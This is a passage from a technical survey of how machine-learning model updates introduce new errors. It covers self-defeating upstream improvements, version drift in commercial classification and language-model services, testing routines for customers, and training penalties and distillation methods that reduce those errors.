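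Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, studied what happens after retraining. They call an update a self-defeating improvement if the updated model gets better at its own task but at least one model downstream gets worse, even though the developer has retrained everything downstream. Write $\ell$ for a model's loss on a fixed test set, where lower is better. If $v'$ replaces the upstream model $v$, and $w'$ is the retrained version of the downstream model $w$, the update is self-defeating when

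$$\ell_v(v') \le \ell_v(v) \quad \text{but} \quad \ell_w(w') > \ell_w(w)$$

To explain how this can happen, they split the downstream model's avoidable loss into three parts. Let $L^*$ be the lowest loss that anything could reach on the downstream task from the original inputs. Let $L_{any}$ be the lowest loss that any downstream model could reach using the upstream model's output, $L_{type}$ the lowest for the type of model the developer has chosen, and $L_w$ the loss of the model that training actually produces. Then

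$$L_w - L^* = \underbrace{(L_{any} - L^*)}_{\text{upstream error}} + \underbrace{(L_{type} - L_{any})}_{\text{downstream approximation error}} + \underbrace{(L_w - L_{type})}_{\text{downstream estimation error}}$$

If the retrained downstream model is worse than before, at least one of these terms has grown.

Suppose an upstream model estimates a room's temperature from a camera image, and a downstream model uses the estimate to decide whether the room is comfortable, meaning between 18 and 24 degrees. If a new version of the upstream model is much better on very hot rooms but a little worse around 18 and 24 degrees, its average error falls. The upstream error still grows, because the downstream model loses information that it needs and can't recover. Wu and colleagues give the example of an image model that gets better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs in nearly the same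 way, which would make a downstream model worse at recognising dog breeds.

The downstream approximation error grows when the downstream model is too simple to use the better input. Suppose the downstream model predicts whether a room is comfortable but can learn only one temperature cut-off, and the old upstream model reported every hot room as cold. The rule "comfortable if above 18" worked perfectly. The new upstream model reports hot rooms correctly, so comfortable rooms lie between cold and hot ones, and no single cut-off can separate them from both.

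If the downstream model can learn two cut-offs, the problem may be too little training data. With only a few examples, none of them from a hot room, training will find the lower cut-off and miss the upper one. This is a downstream estimation error, and more data would fix it. Fixing the approximation error requires a more flexible downstream model, and fixing the upstream error requires a different upstream model.

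### Two models whose errors cancel

A pipeline that combines two upstream models can go wrong in another way. Suppose a security system must report whether anyone is in a picture. One model detects adults and another detects children, and the downstream model gets only their yes-or-no answers. The old adult detector takes tall children for adults, and the child detector misses the same children. Here are their answers on 100 pictures:

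| Picture shows | Pictures | Old adult detector | New adult detector | Child detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adult | 40 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A small child | 20 | No | No | Yes |
| A tall child | 10 | Yes (wrong) | No | No (wrong) |
| Nobody | 30 | No | No | No |

With the old detectors, the rule "someone is there if either answer is yes" is right on all 100 pictures. The new adult detector makes no mistakes, but both detectors now answer no for tall children, just as they do for empty pictures. The downstream model can't tell these 40 pictures apart, however long it trains. The best it can do is report nobody for all of them, which is wrong 10 times, so replacing the old adult detector with a perfect one raises the system's error rate from 0% to 10%.

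Wu and colleagues use the term "upstream compatibility error" for the part of the upstream error that comes from pairing poorly matched models. In this example it rises from 0% to 10%, because the child detector was an ideal match for the old adult detector but is a bad match for the new one. If the same team controls both detectors, it can solve the problem by improving the child detector as well.

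Their illustration, in which three models sort points on a plane into two classes, has the same outcome. It works only if the perfected model and the downstream model have different tasks, since otherwise the downstream model could copy the perfected model's predictions and be perfect too. In a second illustration, the improved model makes the same predictions as its partner, so the downstream model loses whatever the old version added. They admit that both cases may look contrived, but they expect related errors when the tasks are related, as when one model predicts whether a user will click on an advertisement and another predicts whether the user will buy the product.

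The adult detector's update would pass any test of backward compatibility. The updated detector makes no errors, so its BTC is 100% and its BEC is undefined.

### The driving experiment

Wu and colleagues also produced self-defeating improvements in a system like those in self-driving cars. It uses two cameras side by side. An upstream model estimates disparity, the distance each point shifts between the two images, which is larger for nearby objects. A fixed formula converts disparity into distance from the cameras, and detectors use the resulting three-dimensional map to find cars and pedestrians.

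The team trained the old disparity model to minimise errors in distance and the new one to minimise errors in disparity. The average disparity error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They then trained two kinds of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on the output of each version. The table shows average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there.

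| Task and detector | Old disparity model | New disparity model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN trained only on nearby ones | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet trained only on nearby ones | 44.10 | 46.14 |

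Car detection probably fell because the new upstream disparity model is less accurate than the old one beyond 20 metres, where most cars are. Its error rose there from about 1.1 to 1.2, though it fell from 1.32 to 1.21 at closer range. The drops in detection are only about a point, and the tables don't show variation between training runs, so chance could account for some of the decline.

The large drop for pedestrians needs another explanation, since the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparity model is better. Wu and colleagues suspected that the detectors had more trouble learning what a pedestrian looks like because their training data included distant pedestrians, which had become noisier. When the team trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, both did better with the new disparity model than with the old one.

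This supports their diagnosis, but Point-RCNN only recovered roughly its original score, reaching at best 34.20 with the new disparity model compared with 34.42 before. Frustum PointNet did improve, from 43.02 to 46.14. Perfect disparities would have raised Point-RCNN to 55.19 for pedestrians and 68.06 for cars, so better distance information can help. The new model was better by a measure that didn't match what the detectors needed.

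### Better search and the answers it leads to

Self-defeating improvements are probably the exception. In *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) chose a language model separately for each step of several pipelines. They found that improving one step while keeping the others fixed often improves the final result, though they acknowledge that the assumptions behind their mathematical analysis don't always hold. In one test, the first step had to find an arithmetic problem in a long table and the second had to solve it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right problem but failed to solve it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did the reverse. Using Claude for the first step and Gemini for the second always gave the right answer. A search that evaluated each swap only by the final score got stuck on poor combinations, because a better part may not help until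 another part improves too.

The evidence is more mixed for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, trained a search component on AI policy documents. Its score for placing a relevant passage near the top rose from 0.64 to as much as 0.75, though it found fewer of the relevant passages within the top 20. The accuracy of the answers fell from 0.605 to 0.580. With only 300 questions, a drop that small may be chance, but there is no sign that the higher search score helped. *MAM-AI* (2026), on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, also reports that better search did not improve the answers, and attributes this to the small language model that writes them.

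*RAGFlip*, from October 2026, tracks individual queries instead of average scores. It replaces BM25, a standard formula for matching words, with each of three neural search components, BGE, E5 and SPLADE. A search succeeds if its first ten results include a passage that human judges marked as relevant. Each query therefore succeeds or fails under each component, so BEC can be computed from the published counts. E5 fails on 493 of the 3,452 real search queries in the Natural Questions collection. BM25 succeeded on 63 of those and failed on the other 430, so BEC is 430 out of 493, or 87%.

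| Collection | New failures among all E5 failures | BEC | Chance level | Corrected BEC | BTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 63 of 493 | 87% | 54% | 72% | 96% |
| HotpotQA | 156 of 332 | 53% | 12% | 46% | 98% |
| FiQA | 38 of 215 | 82% | 53% | 63% | 88% |

HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, has the highest BTC and the lowest BEC. BM25 succeeded on 6,484 of its 7,405 queries. E5 fails on only a small share of those queries, but they make up nearly half of its few failures. Adjusting one of BM25's two settings lost only 9 of the 6,484 successes, compared with 125 to 156 for the neural components.

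To find out whether the lost queries mattered, *RAGFlip* gave the passages from the old and new searches to the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared its answers on HotpotQA. As a control, it repeated this with the same number of randomly chosen queries on which both searches had succeeded.

| New search component | Lost queries | Answer went from right to wrong | The same among control queries |
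|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 143 | 24 (17%) | 9 (6%) |
| E5 | 156 | 33 (21%) | 2 (1%) |
| SPLADE | 125 | 19 (15%) | 9 (7%) |

Most of the 424 lost queries did no harm, mainly because the language model had already answered 345 of them wrongly with the old passages. Of the 79 it had answered correctly, 76 became wrong. A stronger language model that made better use of the old passages would probably have lost many more answers.

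Even the small percentages for the control queries matter, because there are so many queries of that kind. For BGE, both searches succeeded on 6,341 queries. If 6% of those answers went from right to wrong, that is about 400 new errors, compared with 24 among the lost queries. The same calculation gives about 460 against 19 for SPLADE, and about 80 against 33 for E5. These are rough estimates from a handful of cases, and other answers improved, but they suggest that most of the new answer errors come from queries on which the search component made no new error. It found a relevant passage both times, but the other passages or their order changed.

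BEC for the search component therefore helps show which queries to inspect first, since answers broke at least twice as often among the lost queries as among the controls. It can't predict how many final answers will break, because that depends on how the next component uses the search output, including differences that don't count as errors, and on whether that component relied on mistakes that the update fixed.

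### Replaying the pipeline and tracing the changes

The remedy is to apply the same four counts to the pipeline's final output. The developer runs the same inputs through the old and new pipelines, saves every component's output, and treats each pipeline as a single classifier. BEC then covers the mistakes that users will notice.

Everything except the update has to stay the same, including the test software. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) treats the scripts that prepare inputs and score results as part of the system under test, since a change to them can look like a change in the model. Replaying stored inputs isn't enough if the system's decisions affect what it encounters next. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found in simulation that errors on recorded data were an even poorer guide to actual driving than earlier studies had reported,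 because small errors can build up into a collision.

The old pipeline should run at least twice on each input, to show how much its output varies without any update. *QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) measured this variation in a company's conversational assistant built from several language-model steps. With a fixed seed and settings meant to remove randomness, 92% of repeated runs on the same input still differed somewhere in their output, and 13% took a different route through the pipeline, for example by calling another tool.

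For each final answer that changed, the developer can then look for the cause:

1. Compare the updated component's output in the two runs. If it is identical, the update didn't cause the change.
2. If it differs, insert the new output into the old run and rerun only the later steps, several times. The update is responsible if the final answer changes more often than it does in repeated runs of the old pipeline.
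3. Record whether the component had made a new error, fixed an old one, or given a different output that was equally right. A cluster of broken answers behind fixed errors means that something downstream was compensating for them.
4. If the downstream models have been retrained as well, run the new component with both their old and their retrained versions. This separates the damage from the update itself from what retraining repaired or added.

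In the two-detector example, the third step would place all ten broken answers under fixed errors, and the fourth step would show that retraining the final model repaired none of them.

Swapping one part at a time also speeds up ordinary development. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026), based on a year of running such pipelines in a company, reports that this shortened the average cycle for improving a model from two or three weeks to two or three days.

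### Choosing which parts to retest

A large system may have hundreds of downstream components, and retesting them all after every update takes a lot of work. Nilayam and Nayak propose retesting only those that the change is likely to affect. They measure the change in a component's output on a scale suited to the type of output. For a category, the change is 0 if the category stays the same and 1 if it doesn't. For a set of documents, it is the share of documents that appear in only one of the two versions. The sensitivity of a link between two components is the average ratio of the change in the downstream output to the change in the upstream output.

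In a second company pipeline, changes in the output of the first language model grew ninefold at the step that ranks search results, then shrank to about a third at the step that writes the answer. Multiplying the two factors gives 3.1, close to the 3.0 measured end to end.

Each link also gets a drift budget, which is the amount of upstream change above which the downstream component is likely to change by more than its usual random variation:

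$$\text{budget} = \text{smallest } t \text{ such that } P(d_{down} > \text{noise} \mid d_{up} > t) \ge \alpha$$

Here $d_{up}$ and $d_{down}$ are the changes in the two components' outputs, and the team chooses the probability $\alpha$. After an update, the developer measures the change in the updated component's output on a set of test inputs and retests each downstream component whose budget the change exceeds. Some links in the study had a budget of zero, and others never reached the chosen probability.

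Even a small change can be unsafe. In some runs, the output of the assistant's planning step changed by only about 0.01, but the change included a category that changed the run's route. The size of a change also doesn't indicate whether it is for better or worse.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, ran into this second problem with simulated robots. Their robots do a task in four phases (reach, grasp, lift and place), each with its own learned controller, and they trained four versions of every controller. On a task in which two arms put a peg into a hole, one reaching controller succeeded 88% of the time when it controlled the whole task alone, while no other controller exceeded 32%. Bringing it into a robot raised the success rate by 46 to 55 percentage points. But it ranked only third of four in how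 differently it moved from the other reaching controllers, so a rule based on the size of the change would have overlooked it. Checking which files had changed didn't help either, because the training code was the same for every version and the parameter file was always different, so such a rule retests either nothing or everything.

Testing each controller alone worked better. The team simulated 48 updates, half of which failed to improve the robot's success rate over 100 attempts and counted as harmful. They compared three ways of deciding whether to accept an update, each allowing for a drop of up to 5 points:

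| Method | Correct decisions | Harmful updates accepted | Cost of full tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the controller alone | 36 of 48 | 11 of 24 | None |
| Test the whole robot every time | 36 of 48 | 12 of 24 | 100% |
| Test the whole robot only if the two controllers score within 10 points of each other | 39 of 48 | 9 of 24 | 50% |

The 5-point allowance explains why testing the whole robot every time isn't the best method, even though the same tests determined which updates were harmful. Eleven of its 12 mistakes were drops that the allowance permits, and the other was a tie. The combined method leads by only three updates, and that lead disappeared in one of two checks that used separate attempts for deciding and for scoring.

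A better reason to prefer the combined method is that it accepted no updates that lowered the robot's success rate by 5 points or more. The published counts imply that testing the controller alone accepted three. The combined method also took half as much effort as testing the whole robot every time.

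## When the classifier is a service that someone else updates

Many organisations send their images or text to a commercial classification service and pay per request. The provider can replace the model at any time, sometimes without telling anyone, and customers have no say in how it trains the new one. To compare the two models, a customer needs saved answers from the old one or continued access to it.

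### Services that changed between 2018 and 2022

In *Losing Confidence in Quality* (2019), Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues repeatedly sent the same photographs to the image-labelling services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft over 11 months. One service, which they don't identify, changed its top label for 16.2% of the 1,650 photographs in one collection and 5.9% of the 5,000 in another. The providers didn't tell developers about such changes. Two of the services also changed the capitalisation of their labels, which is enough to break a program that looks for "dog" and gets "Dog".

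A changed label isn't always an error. A follow-up paper, *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues, 2020), gives examples in which the top label for a picture changed from "tennis" to "sports" or from "skiing" to "snow". The old and new labels may both be right, but a program that collects tennis pictures would now miss the one labelled "sports".

The largest record that includes correct answers is *HAPI* (History of APIs), a dataset of 1.76 million predictions from commercial services. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) sent the same inputs to services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and others between 2020 and 2022, so any difference comes from the service and not from the data. Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset they tested, improving in some and worsening in others. Some services gave the same answers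 in all three years, including Baidu's sentiment service, which decides whether a review is positive or negative.

Amazon's sentiment service did change, and its BEC can be estimated. The paper reports how many answers differed between two years, averaged over the three possible pairs of years. Amazon's accuracy was almost identical in 2021 and 2022, which suggests a single update between the 2020 and 2021 tests. Two of the three pairs then span the update, so it changed 1.5 times as many answers as the published average. With only two categories, each changed answer is either a new error or a fixed one, and the change in accuracy gives the split:

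| Reviews | Accuracy in 2020 | Accuracy in 2021 | New errors, out of all reviews | BEC | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films, English) | 79.1% | 78.0% | 9.1% | 59% | 21% |
| Yelp (businesses, English) | 86.9% | 88.9% | 2.2% | 80% | 13% |
| Waimai (food delivery, Chinese) | 82.4% | 84.9% | 3.1% | 79% | 18% |
| Shop (online shopping, Chinese) | 89.0% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 76% | 11% |

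After the update, the service's accuracy on film reviews fell by only about one percentage point, but about 17% of its answers changed, and about 40% of its errors were ones the old version had not made.

Errors can also move from one group of people to another. Microsoft's speech service recognised between 98.5% and 98.8% of the spoken digits in the AudioMNIST collection in all three years, but the gap in accuracy between its best-recognised and worst-recognised accents changed by more than three percentage points.

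Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) found in *Did the Model Change?* that the accuracy of IBM's speech service on the same recordings fell from 98.3% in 2020 to 91.2% in 2021, partly because it had started misclassifying "four" as "five". The old version had failed on only 1.7% of the recordings, so at most 1.7 points of the new version's 8.8% error rate can be shared errors, and BEC was at most 19%. By 2022, accuracy was back at 98.5%, so a customer who tested the service only in 2020 and 2022 would have missed the drop.

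Confidence scores changed too. On another set of spoken digits, the accuracy of Microsoft's service fell from 82.7% to 81.1% between 2020 and 2021, while its average confidence rose by about 32 points on the recordings where its answer stayed the same. A customer who had a clerk check every answer below a fixed confidence would probably have caught far fewer mistakes after the update.

### Language models as classifiers

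In 2023, three members of the HAPI team compared two dated snapshots of ChatGPT and found that its behaviour had shifted. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes this as early large-scale evidence of such shifts in commercial language models. Studies from 2026 cover many more versions and track individual answers.

The relevance-grading study by Yu and colleagues is the most useful for BEC because it reports new errors for many updates. They describe these rates as shares of the older version's correct grades, but the rates match their accuracy table only if they are shares of all grades. The 5.7% reported for the Gemini Flash Lite update therefore corresponds to about 11% of the grades that the older version got right. The table uses accuracies averaged over their two test collections. With the short prompt, the model grades a passage directly, while with the rubric it first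 rates how well the passage answers a list of questions.

| Update | Prompt | Accuracy | BEC | Corrected BEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | Short | 58% to 37% | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | Rubric | 45% to 48% | 78% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | Short | 59% to 46% | 58% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | Short | 43% to 50% | 90% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | Rubric | 49% to 53% | 75% | 50% |
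| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | Short | 48% to 49% | 95% | 91% |

An update that is harmless with one prompt can do serious harm with another, so a customer can't rely on someone else's test of a new version. The two worst rows have corrected BECs well below those of the retraining baselines, which were all 65% or more. Part of this gap is unavoidable when accuracy falls. GPT-5 mini made so many more mistakes with the short prompt that its BEC could not have exceeded 67%.

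Yu and colleagues checked for random variation by grading one collection three times with each Gemini Flash version, and average accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points. The average doesn't show how many individual grades changed between repeats, since gains and losses cancel.

Some services return a score that the customer turns into a decision. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five version changes in the study made the grades noticeably stricter or more lenient, by up to 133 points. If a school had a fixed pass mark, such a shift could turn many passes into fails, or fails into passes. Recalibrating each version against essays graded by people removed almost all of the average shift, and 30 to 100 such essays gave most of the benefit. The models still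 disagreed about individual essays after recalibration.

### Wrong answers and wrong formats

Every reply in the essay study had the required format, so a format check would have missed the problem. In other updates, most of the new errors are format errors. Suppose a new version gives 35 wrong answers in 1,000, and the old version also got 28 of those wrong. On another 40 items, all of which the old version handled properly, the new version gives the right answer but adds a sentence that makes the reply unreadable to the customer's program. If unreadable replies count as errors, BEC is 28 out of 75, or 37%. If the customer changes the program to ignore the extra sentence, BEC is 28 out of 35, or 80%. The customer needs both numbers, because a better parser fixes the format errors but not the seven new wrong answers.

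Xu and Wu made this comparison for OpenAI's update from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of following precise instructions, the average score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points when surface differences in format were not counted, so almost all of the decline was due to format.

Xu and Wu asked each of their 900 questions 50 times per version and counted a question as changed only if the difference was statistically significant and at least 20 percentage points. This is a much stricter test than Cacioli's index. On 500 difficult knowledge questions, the same update raised the average by 1.4 points; 7.6% of the questions got reliably better and 4.4% got reliably worse. These shares are probably higher than in routine use, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks with many questions that the models answered correctly only some of the time.

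Formatting caused few of the new errors in the relevance grades. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash sort the Gemini Flash versions' new errors by cause. It attributed 4.6% of the errors made with the short prompt to formatting, and none of the errors made with the rubric. It attributed 18.3% of the rubric errors to replies whose reasoning was sound but whose final score contradicted it. The researchers checked 50 of these diagnoses by hand and agreed with them.

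### Prompts and workarounds built for an old model

Developers usually add instructions and examples to a prompt until the model stops making the mistakes they have noticed, so the prompt itself compensates for that model's mistakes. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) report test results for the prompts in Tursio, their company's program for searching business databases in plain English. The prompts passed every test with GPT-4-32k, the model the developers had written them for, but 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview.

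Both newer models made substantive mistakes, such as inventing database columns or leaving out a filter the question implied. GPT-4.5-preview also broke the parser with badly formatted output and messages such as "could not find". OpenAI had warned in its guide to GPT-4.1 that the model follows instructions more literally and infers fewer unstated rules. After the team spelled out those rules in new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

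BEC was 0 for both replacements only because the old model made no errors on these tests for them to repeat. If a team revises a test suite until the old model passes every test, the suite is good for finding new errors but useless for computing BEC.

Developers also compensate for a language model's weaknesses through its harness, or scaffolding, which is the program that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and manages what it can see. Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks too early when it was close to the limit on how much text it could take in, so they made the harness clear that text and start afresh. After trying the same harness on the later Claude Opus 4.5, they used it in *Scaling Managed Agents* as an example of how an assumption about a model's weaknesses can become outdated.

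*Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, because the new model worked differently enough to break the team's assumptions about how to design an agent. The rebuilt version was twice as fast and 12% better on an internal test, and Cognition kept the old version available for customers who preferred it. Both companies were describing their own products, and neither account compares individual errors.

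Some aids built for one model still work after the model changes. In *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested small programs that make a model zoom in on parts of a screenshot before it clicks. They twice moved the programs from a smaller Claude model to a larger one, and no program clearly switched between helping and harming. The type of screenshot mattered more than the change of model. The programs raised accuracy by 10 to 18 points on one benchmark, and on the other they lowered it by up to 10 points or made no difference. Zooming in helps with small details, which may matter to any model, whereas a workaround for one model's habit is useless once the habit is gone. The study didn't cover updates from one dated version of a model to the next.

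### How much harm is on record

In these studies of services and version changes, only one case had a documented effect on work outside the test itself, and none involved harm to a customer, patient or student. Pozzobon and colleagues published that case in 2023, and Yu and colleagues recount it. Updates to a commercial service that scores the toxicity of text had changed earlier research results and even the ranking of the language models that researchers were comparing.

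The other evidence consists of changed predictions, lower benchmark scores and failed tests. Tursio's developers found their problems in testing. The 2020 paper by Cummaudo and colleagues gives an invented example of a fall detector in a care home that stops working properly when a service starts to label some people "child" instead of "person". Harm may well be underreported, since companies have little reason to publish such failures, and a customer who didn't save the old answers can't prove that an update was to blame.

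### What a customer can do

The following routine needs no access to the model's training:

1. Collect a fixed sample of real inputs with correct answers, and keep it separate from the examples used to write prompts and rules. Make it large enough for the current version to get at least 50 to 100 items wrong.
2. Save the current version's full replies to the whole sample, with the date, the model's exact name, the prompt, the settings and any confidence scores. Run it at least twice to measure random variation.
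3. Request a dated version by name if the provider offers one, so that the model changes only when the customer chooses.
4. Rerun the sample on every announced release and also on a schedule, in case of unannounced ones. Compute BEC with unreadable replies counted as errors and again after repairing the format.
5. Switch off each workaround in turn and test the new version without it, then repeat the comparison with the prompts and workarounds that will actually go into use.

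The requests are usually cheap. At the 2022 prices Chen and colleagues recorded, running a sample of 1,000 items cost from 8 cents for Amazon's sentiment service to $21 for Tencent's text recognition.

For larger samples, a method in the 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues can estimate the confusion matrix, a table of how often the service gives each answer for each true category, with up to 90% fewer requests than random sampling. The method groups the items by correct answer and difficulty, then sends more from the groups where the service's answers vary most.

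Comparing the two versions' confusion matrices is a good way to detect a change, but it can't replace BEC. If the old version labels ten of 100 recordings of "four" as "five" and the new one does the same with ten different recordings, the confusion matrix is unchanged although all ten errors are new.

A model's behavior may change even when the user requests a dated version. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o that showed a strong effect in May 2026 and none in June, with eight runs each time. The paper attributes the difference to a silent update, but this is a single case and the provider hasn't confirmed it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next, though random variation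 could also explain the failure.

Providers also retire dated versions. OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting down GPT-4-32k but only three months for GPT-4.5-preview. In the essay study, one model became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through, and all 12 requests to it failed in a routine check. Customers should therefore save the old version's answers well before any retirement date. Once the provider announces a date, they should run both versions side by side while there is still time to rewrite prompts. Switching to another provider is likely to be a much bigger change than accepting the new version. The three image-labelling services that Cummaudo and colleagues tested in 2018 and 2019 all gave the same top label for only 3% to 5% of the photographs.

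### When there are no correct answers to compare with

A customer without labels can still count how often the two versions disagree. Every new error is a disagreement. The other disagreements, which are fixed errors and switches from one wrong answer to another, all fall on items that the old version got wrong. If $D$ is the share of items on which the versions disagree and $e_{old}$ is the old version's error rate, then

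$$\max(0,\ D - e_{old}) \le \text{NFR} \le D$$

and, whenever $D$ is larger than $e_{old}$,

$$\text{BEC} \le \frac{e_{old}}{D}$$

Suppose an earlier test measured the old version's error rate at 5%, and the two versions disagree on 1,200 of 10,000 recent inputs (12%). If the old error rate still holds for these inputs, between 7% and 12% of the answers are new errors and BEC is at most 42%. The customer can work this out without labelling any inputs, but can't tell which of the 1,200 disagreements are the new errors.

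Labelling a random 200 of the 1,200 gives a much better estimate. Suppose 130 are new errors, 50 are fixed errors, and both versions are wrong on the other 20. Scaled up to all 1,200, that gives 780 new errors and 300 fixed ones. The old version made about 500 errors, so about 200 are shared. The new version therefore makes about 980 errors, and BEC is roughly 200 out of 980, or 20%. Labelling 200 items at random from all 10,000 would have found only about 16 new errors. Signals such as a change in the model's probabilities can help decide which disagreements to inspect first, but Sheng and Lu found that no single signal works for every task and update.

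Some of $D$ may be random variation, which the customer can estimate from the repeated runs of the old version. If there are few disagreements, the customer can learn little about BEC from the bounds.

For numerical scores, the customer can check whether the average has shifted. Sunkavalli found that having both versions grade the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, and that detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. This check requires no human grades, but it shows only whether the new version is stricter or more lenient. The customer would need human grades to tell which version is more accurate.

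## Reducing new errors in training and in use

A developer who can retrain the classifier, or keep the old one running, can do more about new errors than a customer of someone else's service. Most methods make the new model behave more like the old one. Every error of the new model is either new or shared with the old one, so if accuracy stays the same, each new error avoided is replaced by a shared one. If the method also lowers accuracy, it adds more shared errors than it removes new ones.

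Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what happens downstream. Suppose that downstream components catch a share $c$ of the shared errors and none of the new ones. A method that adds shared errors then reduces the number of errors that get through if

$$c > 1 - \frac{\text{new errors avoided}}{\text{shared errors added}}$$

If accuracy is unchanged, a method adds one shared error for each new error it avoids, so it is worth using if downstream components catch any of the shared errors. A method that adds four shared errors for each new error it avoids is worth using only if those components catch more than three quarters of the shared errors.

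### A penalty on new errors

The oldest method comes from Bansal and colleagues. Ordinary training minimises a loss $L$, which is large when the model gives the true label $y$ of an input $x$ a low probability. They count the loss again, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, on every training example that the old model got right:

$$L_c = L(x, y, h_{new}) + \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[h_{old}(x) = y] \cdot L(x, y, h_{new})$$

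Here $h_{old}$ and $h_{new}$ are the two models, and the bracketed term is 1 if the old model was right and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda = 1$, an example the old model got right counts twice. The developer needs only the old model's predictions for the training set, so the method adds almost no computation to a training run.

Bansal and colleagues tested the penalty on predictions of reoffending, death in hospital and loan default, training the old model on 200 examples and the new one on 5,000. Without the penalty, BTC was only 40% to 76%, depending on the task and the type of model. As they raised $\lambda$ for logistic regressions, BTC at first improved with little loss of predictive performance, but further gains brought larger and larger losses. Each value of $\lambda$ requires another training run.

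Yan and colleagues tested the same formula on large image classifiers as a "naive" baseline. They say that it doesn't help, because a weight large enough to matter makes the model memorise its training examples. Their own results are more mixed:

| Update | Error rate, without and with penalty | New errors, without and with | BEC, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 retrained, ImageNet | 30.3% → 29.3% | 6.4% → 5.7% | 79% → 81% |
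| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, ImageNet | 25.9% → 24.4% | 4.9% → 3.8% | 81% → 84% |
| ResNet-18 retrained, iNaturalist | 41.1% → 45.5% | 7.8% → 11.1% | 81% → 76% |

On ImageNet the penalty reduced both new errors and total errors, possibly because pictures that were mislabelled or too hard to classify had less relative weight. On iNaturalist it made results much worse. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* also reports mixed results for updates that add categories, with new errors falling from 9.2% to 7.2% on ImageNet but staying at 14.0% on CIFAR-100. The penalty takes so little work to add that it's worth trying, but the results need checking.

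It also offers limited protection against bad training data, because it uses the labels to decide where the old model was right. In one experiment, Srivastava and colleagues swapped labels between 0s and 6s. If, for example, 30% of the 0s were labelled 6 and the old model classified all of the 0s as 0, then $\lambda = 1$ would count the correctly labelled 0s twice and the mislabelled ones once. The wrong labels' share of the total weight would fall from 30% to 18%, but they would still push the new model towards classifying 0s as 6s.

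The penalty can even make matters worse if staff produced the labels by correcting the old model's suggestions. Where they missed a mistake, the wrong label matches the old prediction, so the penalty doubles that label's weight. Srivastava and colleagues conclude from their updates with noisy data that developers need data-cleaning methods that take compatibility into account.

### Imitating the old model

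Instead of giving some true labels more weight, a developer can train the new model to reproduce the old model's probabilities. Machine-learning researchers call this distillation. Bansal and colleagues proposed two variants, which replace the second term of the loss above with $\lambda$ times one of these:

$$D_{imitation} = L(x, h_{old}, h_{new}), \qquad D_{strict} = \mathbf{1}[h_{old}(x) = y] \cdot L(x, h_{old}, h_{new})$$

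The first makes the new model imitate the old one everywhere, including its mistakes, while the second limits the imitation to cases the old model got right.

Focal distillation, the method that Yan and colleagues recommend, combines the two. It adds this term to the ordinary loss:

$$L_{focal} = \sum_i \big[\alpha + \beta \cdot \mathbf{1}[h_{old}(x_i) = y_i]\big] \cdot D\big(h_{new}(x_i), h_{old}(x_i)\big)$$

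Every example has weight $\alpha$, plus $\beta$ if the old model got it right. The distance $D$ can be half the sum of the squared differences between the two models' scores for each category, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The divergence worked well only after Yan and colleagues divided the scores by about 100 before turning them into probabilities, which makes it behave almost like the squared differences.

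Retraining ResNet-18 on ImageNet with different weights gave these results:

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Error rate | New errors | BEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (no distillation) | 30.3% | 6.44% | 79% |
| 0 | 1 (only where the old model was right) | 31.5% | 5.25% | 83% |
| 1 | 0 (ordinary distillation) | 31.1% | 3.90% | 87% |
| 1 | 1 | 30.6% | 2.75% | 91% |
| 1 | 5 | 30.5% | 2.35% | 92% |
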